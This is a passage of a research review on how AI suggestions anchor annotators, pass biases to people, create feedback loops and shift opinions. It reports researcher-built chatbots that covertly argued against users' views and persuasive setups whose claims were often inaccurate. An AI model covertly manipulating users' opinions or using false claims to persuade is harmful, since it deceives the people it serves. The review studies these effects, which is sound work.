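Experts have more knowledge to weigh against a suggestion, and they resist it somewhat better. The most direct evidence comes from *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate in view. The paper models each final answer as a weighted combination of the expert's earlier estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and the AI's, with a weight of 0.44. The typical final answer was therefore a little less than halfway from the expert's first estimate to the AI's. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Under a ten-second limit, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

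The AI's estimates helped on average. Without a time limit, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But the estimates caused more errors than they corrected when the researchers looked only at whether an expert's answer fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing. Good advice led an expert to correct an earlier mistake in 29 of 560 judgments, and bad advice led one to abandon a correct answer in 38.

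Wrong suggestions can make labels much less accurate. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time with correct suggestions and 19.8% with wrong ones. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

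Telling people more about a suggestion does not reliably protect them. Schroeder and colleagues saw little difference when they disclosed that the tags came from AI. The mammography summary also cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which inaccurate advice lowered accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a person. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions, cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased recommendations.

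Two projects with expert annotators found much weaker effects. For *Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026), two pathologists corrected a model's draft of the facts in 893 cancer reports, such as tumor type and stage. They also annotated 196 of the reports without the draft. Kappa differed by only 0.015 on average between the two conditions, and most individual comparisons showed no difference. Both pathologists co-wrote the paper and knew why the comparison mattered. The task also left less room for influence than the vaccine conversations, because the answer was usually written in the report.

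*Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (Belcavello, Matos and colleagues, 2025) describes a linguistic project in which the model's influence was less visible. Five trained annotators marked which "frame", or background scene, each word in Brazilian news reports called to mind. They accepted only 6.6% of the model's suggestions unchanged and deleted about 20%. The number of different frames per document was 81 with suggestions and 68 without, so the model did not narrow the range of labels.

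Even so, the labels moved toward the model's. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the unaided annotations scored 0.63 against the model's output and the aided ones scored 0.78. People can edit nearly every suggestion and still produce labels that favor the model, because they often keep part of what they edit. The low acceptance rate was probably partly due to the quality of the suggestions, since the model on its own supplied only about a third of the required elements. With a better model, annotators would have fewer reasons to object and might find the remaining errors harder to notice.

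### Are aided labels better labels?

A defender of pre-annotation can reply that the unaided labels were not ground truth. Schroeder and colleagues' workers agreed only weakly to moderately without help, so GPT-4's low initial score partly reflects noise in the human labels. The suggestions may have reminded people of labels they had overlooked in a long codebook. Unaided experts also make clear mistakes. Some of the tiny lesions the retina specialists marked were dust on the camera lens, which appeared at the same position in photographs of different patients.

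Researchers can test this reply where an independent answer exists, and it is often right. The pathology experts' estimates improved on average, and so did the clinical staff's complete annotations. *AI Consilium* cites reviews in which clinicians helped by a language model did better on average than clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures, though results varied widely between studies.

More accurate labels can still make a worse test. In an invented example, model A is right on 80 of 100 yes/no items and model B on 85. Unaided people are right on 70, and their errors are unrelated to either model's. People who see A's suggestions are right on 82. They get 76 of A's 80 correct items right, but they repeat A's error on 14 of the other 20.

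| | Correct answers | Agreement with unaided labels | Agreement with labels aided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 62% | 90% |
| Model B | 85% | 64% | 72% |

The aided labels are more accurate than both the unaided labels and A. But they rank A far above B, the better model, while the noisier unaided labels rank the two correctly. Real models share some errors, so aided labels would put B at less of a disadvantage in practice. Aided labels may therefore be the better choice for a medical record or a training set but still be unsuitable for scoring the model that supplied the suggestions.

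Without an independent answer, nobody can tell whether the labels improved. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) describes an attempt to settle such a case by asking experts. The researchers picked 101 texts on which GPT-4's labels for distorted patterns of thinking differed from the original human labels. Three psychology experts compared the two labels for each text without knowing which was which. Their preferences split almost evenly, and they agreed little with one another (kappa = 0.20). The researchers concluded that they could neither confirm nor reject either set of labels. The same is probably true of many of the vaccine labels. When people moved toward GPT-4 on "basing decisions on data," they may have been correcting their labels or only changing their interpretation, and the F1 score would have risen either way.

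### Whether people should grade first

To prevent anchoring, an evaluator can have people judge each item before they see the model's label. Dietz's blog post *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* supports part of the case for this. It says that reviewers who see the judge model's score first tend to confirm it, and that their few corrections then go back into the judge as if they were independent feedback. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), an earlier paper by Dietz and colleagues, calls this the "rubber-stamp effect". It proposes planting wrong labels among the suggestions and rewarding annotators who find them. This would reveal inattentive reviewers, but perhaps not attentive ones persuaded by a plausible suggestion.

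Dietz objects that grading first leaves people without support. Someone who must compress a long answer and complicated criteria into one number will overlook things, and two people will weigh the criteria differently. People may also revise their criteria as they read. The resulting labels are independent of the model but hard to interpret, and the work is so tedious that people lose interest.

*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on guessing speakers' attributes from what they write, illustrates both points. It showed annotators the model's labels only after they had made their own. A later review found that the annotators' original labels were rarely wrong, but that for many attributes they had found only about half of the cases. They had missed, for instance, that a speaker who complains that a dish "doesn't look vegetarian" is probably a vegetarian. The figure exaggerates how much people miss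 in general, because the review covered mainly items on which people and the model disagreed. For the same reason, the corrected labels are not independent of the model, since the review would have missed most errors that both had made. An evaluator who uses this method should keep the original labels for scoring and use the corrected ones for other purposes.

Other kinds of support make labeling easier without showing anyone the model's verdict. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends breaking a complex label into smaller steps with guidance for each. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continually training large models, describes a workflow in which the team looks for gaps in the guidelines before the experts start. The experts then label independently and discuss their differences only afterward.

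Dietz prefers to have experts decide which facts a good answer must contain and a model search the answers for those facts. This uses people for the judgment that most needs them and spares them from reading hundreds of similar texts. It also moves the risk of anchoring to the stage where the facts are chosen. If a model proposes the list of facts, experts may accept it as readily as the crowdworkers accepted GPT-4's tags, and every later score would be based on what the model treated as important.

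## How people and models learn each other's errors

Hiding a model's suggestions prevents anchoring, but people who have worked with the model before may still judge new items as it would. An evaluator who relies on unaided labels needs to know how strong this effect is. Developers also train models on people's answers, so an error that people learned from one model can enter the next model's training data, where it looks like an error people made on their own.

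### Carry-over in a laboratory task

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In the main experiment, judgments passed from people to a neural network, and then from the network to other people.

The first 50 participants each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, with expressions ranging from sad to happy. Each array stayed on screen for half a second, and participants said whether the faces were on average "more sad" or "more happy". Half of the arrays were more sad than happy, but participants called 53% of them "more sad". Most of this small bias came from the first quarter of the task, when they called 57% of the arrays "more sad", compared with 52% afterward.

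The researchers trained a network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays. It classified 65% of them as "more sad". The task was not too hard for this kind of network, which was right 96% of the time when trained on the correct answers. The bias came from the human answers, which were noisy as well as slightly lopsided. People had judged only 63% of the arrays correctly. When a network cannot predict which answer a person would give, it matches more answers by choosing the more common one.

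Tests with two artificial sets of labels, each with 53% "more sad", confirmed this explanation. The network's bias stayed at three percentage points when the labels were otherwise correct, but it classified every array as "more sad" when they were otherwise random. A model is therefore most likely to exaggerate a human bias where human labels are inconsistent, as they often are for matters of taste or tone.

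In the third stage, 50 new people judged 150 arrays on their own and called 49.9% of them "more sad". They then judged 300 more, and for each of these they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the network disagreed with them, they switched 33% of the time.

The answers they gave before seeing the network's answer also changed. They called 50.7% of the arrays "more sad" in the first block of 50 and 61.4% in the last, with an overall average of 56.3%. By the end, they had moved about three quarters of the way from their own baseline to the network's 65%.

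Anchoring cannot explain this change, because these participants gave their first answer to each array before seeing the network's. The network could influence that answer only through what they had learned from earlier arrays. An evaluator who recorded only the first answers would therefore still have collected labels that drifted toward the network's.

Part of the rise in agreement comes from people saying "more sad" more often. Suppose the network calls 65% of the arrays "more sad" and its answers are otherwise unrelated to people's. If people go from saying "more sad" 50% of the time to 61.4%, their agreement with the network rises from 50% to about 53.4%. Cohen's kappa would remove this part of the increase, but not any part that came from people and the network making the same mistakes on the same arrays.

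### Whether it matters that the source is an AI

Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with people in place of the network. Fifty participants saw the first group's answers to 100 arrays and then judged ten new ones, calling 54.8% "more sad". This was close to the first group's 53%, so people did not exaggerate the bias as the network had. Another 50 participants then saw these answers, and the new participants' first answers hardly changed.

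Two other groups received false information about the source. One saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and the other saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI.

| Actual source | Source that participants believed in | Switched after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| Network | Person | 17% | 3.9 points |
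| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Whether participants switched answers depended mainly on who they believed they were seeing answers from. When they believed it was an AI, they switched to its answer about a third of the time, whoever had produced it. Their first answers depended more on the answers they had seen, although the belief also had an effect as the blocks went on.

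These results do not show that people learn a bias more readily from an AI than from an equally biased person. The network leaned toward "more sad" by 15 points and the human sources by five, so participants with human sources had less bias to learn. Participants who thought the human answers came from an AI chose "more sad" 54.6% of the time in their last block, about as often as their source did. Those who thought the network was a person also became more biased. A fairer comparison would use human answers as biased and consistent as the network's.

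But real models tend to be more consistent than people, and Glickman and Sharot argue that this makes a model's bias easier to learn. They add that it can be rational to learn from a source one believes to be better at the task, even if the source turns out to be biased.

### Learning from an accurate model

A second experiment shows that carry-over can also improve judgment. In it, 120 people watched a cloud of moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage moved from left to right. They worked with three algorithms in turn for 30 trials each. One always gave the correct percentage, one overestimated it by about 25 points on average, and one made random errors as large as the biased algorithm's.

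Participants gave their own estimate and chose how much weight to give the algorithm's before seeing it. With the biased algorithm, their average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 percentage points. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The effects were larger with longer exposure. In follow-up groups of 50 people who worked with only one algorithm for five blocks, the biased algorithm increased bias by five points and the accurate one reduced error by 3.6 points.

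Both follow-up groups had moved toward their algorithm's estimates, so an agreement metric would have risen in both. Only a comparison with the correct percentages shows that one group had become more accurate while the other had learned an error. Asking participants would not have revealed this, because they reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had changed their estimates by similar amounts.

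How much error carries over depends on the task. In the main dot experiment, people took on less than a tenth of the biased algorithm's error, far less than with the faces.

### Carry-over after the model has gone

In both tasks, the AI was still taking part when people gave their first answers, so people may have been guessing what it would answer without adopting its standard as their own. A stricter test is to remove the AI before people answer.

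Glickman and Sharot tested whether images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, shift people's judgments. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the images showed White men, well above the share of White men in that job. Participants first chose, from six faces of different races and genders, the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at sets of three generated images for 1.5 seconds each and repeated the first task with no generated images in view. They chose White men 32.4% of the time before seeing the images and 38.2% afterward. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the rate went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

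Working independently, Vicente and Matute (2023) had already found the same kind of effect in a different task. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, they asked people to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue made up of dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample with more dark cells was positive and one with more light cells was negative. For the rest, the rule was reversed. A simulated AI gave correct advice except on samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells, where it was always wrong.

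In the second experiment, 199 people classified 60 samples, and about half of the people had AI advice. Everyone then classified another 25 samples without it. During the advice phase, the assisted group got 35% of the 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 6% in the unassisted group. After the advice stopped, the assisted group still got 18% wrong, compared with 5%. In a third experiment, the assisted group's error rate barely fell when the advice stopped, from 37% to 33%. Working unaided first did not protect the comparison group, whose error rate rose from 7% to 37% once the advice began.

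All these errors matched the AI's answers. If an evaluator had scored the AI against the unaided labels from the third experiment, its agreement on the samples it always got wrong would have been 33% with the group that had seen its advice and 7% with the group that had not yet seen it.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have learned a new criterion from the AI, or they may have stopped looking closely at the samples and needed time to resume. The pattern of errors favors the first. General inattention should also have caused mistakes on samples with 60% dark cells, where the difference between the colors was just as small, but the groups that had earlier received AI help got only 1% to 2% of those wrong. They also tended to extend the AI's error to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule did not cover. In the third experiment, they classified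 an average of 3.7 of the five such samples in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 2.7 in the group that had not yet seen its advice.

Warnings about AI error seem to help, but not completely. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, told some participants that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave a third group no figure. After the AI was turned off, the groups got 7%, 13% and 19% of the critical samples wrong, though these differences were not statistically significant. In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias reduced the bias people acquired. In a third, people who had both the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

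These experiments took place within single sessions, with the unaided phase directly after the aided one. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts. There is less evidence from ordinary work. Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believed that the clinicians had intuitively worked out which criteria the model used. The laboratory evidence for carry-over is good, but it does not establish the lasting shift across many people that drift requires.

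### A mathematical model of the loop

The experiment with faces did not complete the loop, because nobody retrained the network on the third group's answers. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model what could happen if the exchange continued in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They use "lock-in" for a state in which a belief becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge.

In one model, one AI system and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. At each step, everyone takes a new measurement with random error. The people report their current belief and their confidence in it to the AI, which combines the reports and sends the result back. The people then combine that result with their own measurements. They do not talk to one another.

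Each side mistakes the other's belief for new evidence. Suppose Ana measures a quantity and tells the AI she thinks it is about 12. The AI's estimate moves toward 12, and Ana takes this as independent support for her view. She reports greater confidence, which moves the AI's estimate further. They have now counted her original measurement several times without measuring anything new.

Confidence here means precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of a belief. Let *p* be the precision that comes from someone's own measurements, *h* a person's total precision and *a* the AI's. The weight λ₁ is the fraction of each person's reported precision that the AI accepts, and λ₂ is the fraction of the AI's that each person accepts. Then

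*a*ₜ₊₁ = *p*ₜ₊₁ + (*N* − 1)λ₁*h*ₜ

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *p*ₜ₊₁ + λ₂*a*ₜ.

Putting the first equation into the second gives a person's confidence two steps later:

*h*ₜ₊₂ = *p*ₜ₊₂ + λ₂*p*ₜ₊₁ + (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂*h*ₜ.

The last term is old confidence that has traveled to the AI and back. If (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1, this echo fades, and people's beliefs converge on the true number. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially. Confidence from real measurements grows only in proportion to time, so new evidence soon counts for almost nothing and beliefs freeze. The threshold is

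(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1.

With one AI and 100 people, *N* is 101. If both weights are 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, exactly on the threshold. Beliefs still converge on the truth there, but people become overconfident along the way. Small changes in the weights then make a large difference:

| Both weights | (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ | One unit of confidence after 20 round trips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
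| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.015 | Beliefs reach the truth |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1 | Beliefs reach the truth, with overconfidence |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 45 | Beliefs freeze |

Once beliefs stop changing, people and the AI agree almost perfectly and are very confident. An agreement metric would be near its maximum even if the shared belief were inaccurate.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem proves that above the threshold, the probability that beliefs settle on exactly the true number is zero. They may still settle close to it, so the phrase "lock-in to a false belief" suggests more than the theorem proves. The remaining error comes mainly from the earliest measurements, and when 100 people measure independently, their errors partly cancel. The error would be larger if people shared a bias or the AI started with one, but the basic model includes neither.

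The threshold also depends on how the AI combines reports. With fixed weights, each additional user adds to the AI's confidence, so a large enough population always crosses the threshold. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust may fall as a group grows. If the AI gives all its users together a weight of 1, so that λ₁ = 1 / (*N* − 1), the product is λ₂. Then, however many users there are, beliefs freeze only if people give the AI's reported confidence more weight than its face value.

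The model also assumes that nobody notices the double counting. Someone who knew that the AI had learned from its users could discount its answer. Qiu and colleagues extend the result to weights that differ between people and change slowly over time, but the extended result still requires the combined feedback to stay above the threshold.

Forces outside the model can also work against lock-in. People check facts, and models acquire some abilities from sources other than human opinion. For instance, when a developer trains a model on problems with checkable answers, the model gets evidence that its users did not supply. Qiu and colleagues leave open how strong these forces are compared with the feedback. The forces are probably weakest on questions of value or taste, where there is little to check an answer against.

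The researchers also tested the loop in ordinary language, using a small language model to simulate 100 people with views on four contested topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model acted as an authority that summarized the group's views and reported them back. Opinions converged toward one end of the scale on all four topics. This shows that the mechanism can operate on written opinions, but the simulated people all came from the same model and followed instructions about how far to trust the authority, while real people may be less compliant.

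### Looking for the loop in chatbot conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in actual use by analyzing WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The conversations took place over a year on a website that gave access to OpenAI's models. The researchers reasoned that if models reinforce ideas they have learned from people, the variety of ideas in users' messages should fall, and fall faster after a model trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

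The researchers first removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use. They then used a language model to list the concepts in the remaining conversations, and arranged these in a tree with related concepts on the same branch. Their main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

The diversity score depends on how far apart two concepts chosen at random from a set tend to be in the tree. It is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, a set would score 0.5 if the smallest branch containing each pair held 1,000 concepts.

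The diversity of value-laden concepts fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. Across all concepts, diversity fell for both models. People may have used the two models for different tasks, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the large gap in value-laden concepts.

The stronger evidence comes from the dates when the website switched to a new model version. The researchers used a regression kink design, which fits one curve to the data before a date and another to the data after it, then tests whether the slope changes abruptly at that date. Most other influences, such as a gradual change in the user population, should not change the slope on that particular day. On the main measure, the diversity of value-laden concepts turned downward at all three switches they could test, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. For the later GPT-3.5 switch, however,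 other measures of diversity did not clearly fall, and one pointed upward.

The total could fall because different people were using the site, so the researchers also followed the most active 1% of users. They tested whether an individual's diversity was lower after more version changes, allowing for time, language and other differences. The estimate was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two. On the main measure, the *p*-value was 0.07.

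This is early evidence. A new version differs from the old one in more than the date of its training data. If it handles some tasks better, people may start to use it differently on the day it arrives, which would bend the curve even without any feedback of beliefs. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occur, and they call for randomized experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters chatbot answers.

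The diversity score also does not measure human judgment directly. It is based on which concepts appear in people's messages, and two users who mention abortion may hold opposite views on it. Messages can become more homogeneous without anyone moving toward the model's position. The WildChat results are compatible with a loop in which people and models reinforce each other's errors, but they do not show that one exists.

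### When people lose skill

A human baseline can also get worse because people lose practice. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, this share fell from 28.4% in the three months before the system arrived to 22.4% in the three months after. In examinations with AI during the later period, it was 25.3%. Within that period, the AI appears to add 2.9 points, but the share was still lower than what the doctors had achieved without AI before the system arrived. The study was not randomized, and the number of examinations nearly doubled in the second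 period, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

Unlike circular agreement, this could lower an agreement metric, because doctors who overlook polyps that the AI marks agree with it less. But comparing the AI's skill with the doctors' makes the AI look better, because the doctors' performance has declined.

The evidence for such a decline is still limited. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of it in medicine only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. Less experienced doctors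 found one in 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss or gain.

Timing may explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. If so, raters who label without AI in the morning and work with it in the afternoon may show the same loss as the Polish doctors.

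## How far AI changes opinions, in experiments and in daily use

The carry-over experiments used faces, moving dots and tissue samples, mostly within a single session. Many human reference datasets record opinions instead, such as whether a policy is fair or an action is wrong. How far those opinions drift toward a model's depends on how much one exposure moves a person, how many people are exposed in ordinary life, and how long the change lasts. Most studies measure only the first, because the researchers decide who is exposed.

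### Autocomplete that takes a side

A model can shift a person's opinion without arguing openly. For *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) had 2,582 people write about contested issues. Some used an assistant that offered to complete their sentences, and the researchers had set it to favor one side.

In the first experiment that Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in education. Some wrote unaided, while others saw pro-testing suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which they could accept by pressing a key. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing without the assistant. On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the suggestions ended up almost half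 a point closer to the model's position than people who wrote unaided. The list had a weaker effect.

The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because people who reject every suggestion may differ from the rest. But it suggests that evaluators cannot rule out AI influence by checking that raters wrote every word themselves.

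In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who used the assistant moved from this baseline toward the side it favored, while the control group's did not.

About three quarters of the participants who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that it had influenced them. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, nor did telling others about it immediately afterward. Vicente and Matute's warnings about AI error had helped somewhat, but their participants could check the advice against a visible rule, which essay writers cannot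 do.

Participants took the final survey right after writing the essay, so they may have adjusted their answers to match what they had just written. Williams-Ceci mentions this as one possible explanation. The experiments do not show whether the shift lasted. Even a brief shift could affect labels, because some projects ask raters to write a justification before giving a score, and a justification suggested by the software may influence that score.

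### Conversations meant to persuade

The largest body of evidence comes from chatbots that researchers told to change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to move them to a set position, and then rated the statement again. Across the conditions, final agreement averaged 9.4 points higher than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

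Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 shifted people's opinions 41% and 52% more, respectively, than a 200-word message from the same model. Instructing the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to the person added only 0.4 points.

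An automated check, which the researchers compared with professional fact-checkers' ratings, rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but in the most persuasive set-ups about 30% were inaccurate. Participants may therefore have learned something true, something false or both, and the size of the shift does not show which.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to prepare, but the AI systems still shifted people's opinions 4.6 points further. The AI replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of debaters who had received coaching. Much of a chatbot's advantage therefore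 seems to come from how much material it delivers, which matters when judging how far a passing remark can change opinions.

Some people move away from a chatbot's position. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, had 336 Americans discuss defense spending with a chatbot that appealed to particular values. On average, people moved toward the chatbot's side, but a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favored cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favored increases, hardening their original positions. An average can hide this kind of split, but the larger experiments make it unlikely that exposure to one model usually pushes people apart. Among people in the 2026 study who at first opposed the position being argued for, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to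 34% after talking with human persuaders.

### Shifts without an instruction to persuade

Commercial chatbots do not ordinarily have instructions to win people over on a political issue. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, came closer to ordinary use by leaving that instruction out. They asked 616 people how far feminism had gone, on a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Most participants then spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers gave the model no stance for one group and told it to maintain one side of the question, if it could, for two others. A control group only recorded their own views aloud.

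Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points toward "not far enough" when the model held that stance, and 0.38 points toward "too far" when it held the opposite one. When the model had no stance, they moved 0.37 points toward "not far enough". People who initially disagreed with that position moved more.

The group without an assigned stance is the most relevant to drift, because a widely used model that leans one way by default could pull many people in the same direction without anyone intending it. Flattery does not seem to explain the shift. A judge model found excessive agreeableness in 98% of the conversations without a stance, but across all conversations this behavior was not associated with how far people's opinions moved, though it made people feel that the model shared their views.

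The control group spoke alone, so discussing the question with anyone might have caused part of the shift in opinion. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have given a more socially acceptable answer the second time. The study covered only one topic and one model, which its developer has since retired.

### Moral judgments and the middle of the scale

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report shifts in moral ratings that were still present after two weeks. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated eight scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each scene, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the scene again. The chatbot discussed four of the scenes and tried to change the ratings,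 and for the other four it chatted about neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven participants rated all the scenes again 14 to 16 days later.

| Average rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
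| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 (the middle of the scale), for strictness if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. It therefore nearly always pushed ratings toward the middle, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway.

Suppose a woman would usually rate a scene 6.5 but gives it 7.5 today because she is in a bad mood. Her next rating will probably be closer to 6.5 whatever she does in between, an effect called regression to the mean. Because the chatbot argued for leniency after she gave the 7.5, her return to her usual view would look like successful persuasion.

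The paper's main comparison does not remove this problem. For scenes that the chatbot argued about, the researchers counted any movement in its direction as positive. For control scenes, they counted rises as positive and falls as negative. If the chatbot argued for a lower rating, a fall from 8 to 7 would add 0.125 to the persuasion score, but the same fall in a control scene would subtract 0.125 from the control score. If ratings drift toward the middle from both ends, the changes partly cancel in the control condition but add up in the persuasion condition.

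Teng and colleagues reply to the objection in their supplement by splitting the control scenes into those that people first rated above 5 and those they first rated below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly the second time, while ratings of the scenes the chatbot argued about moved in both directions. This is a good answer for the immediate effect.

Their answer is weaker for the effect after two weeks. Between the second rating and the follow-up, ratings of the high-rated control scenes fell significantly, as regression to the mean predicts, while ratings of the scenes that the chatbot had argued down stayed where they were. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted, but the fall in the control ratings had shrunk the difference attributable to the chatbot. The paper does not report the most direct test, which would compare the change from the first rating to the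 follow-up with the same change in matched control scenes.

The neutral conversations also never touched on the scenes, so the comparison can't rule out that thinking aloud about a scene for five minutes might moderate a strong rating, whatever the chatbot says. An experiment in which the chatbot sometimes argued for more extreme ratings would separate this effect from that of the chatbot's arguments. The study is reasonable evidence that a short conversation can shift a moral rating, but weak evidence that the shift lasts two weeks.

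### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that participants had the conversation or received the suggestions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people choose what to talk about.

They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks to become familiar with it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

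- 1,422 people used a chatbot with covert instructions to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone
- 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot throughout
- 632 people used the ordinary chatbot and then, in the final survey, had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income

The chatbot had covert instructions to bring up basic income when a conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or poverty. It was to add one or two sentences for or against the policy, at most once per conversation, and not to mention the policy if no natural opening arose. The researchers paid every participant for each week in which that person held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

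Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because many everyday subjects lead to it. They expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to the service for all groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen at least one mention. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

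Three survey questions measured opinion. The table shows how far opinions moved toward the side the chatbot argued for. The effect in standard deviations (SD) is that change divided by the usual spread of answers.

| | Covert argument, eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 SD | 0.31 to 0.41 SD |
| Shift on the five-point answer scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
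| Change in a yes/no vote on paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is only just distinguishable from zero, and it is indistinguishable from zero on the yes/no vote alone. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect and no upward trend. The open conversation had an effect about ten times as large as the covert one on people from the same pool.

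Users of the covert chatbot rated it slightly more biased than the control group rated the ordinary chatbot (by 0.12 SD) and were slightly less inclined to keep using it (by 0.11 SD). A company that tried harder to change users' opinions would probably persuade more people per conversation but might lose users. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracies.

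### Where the tenfold difference comes from

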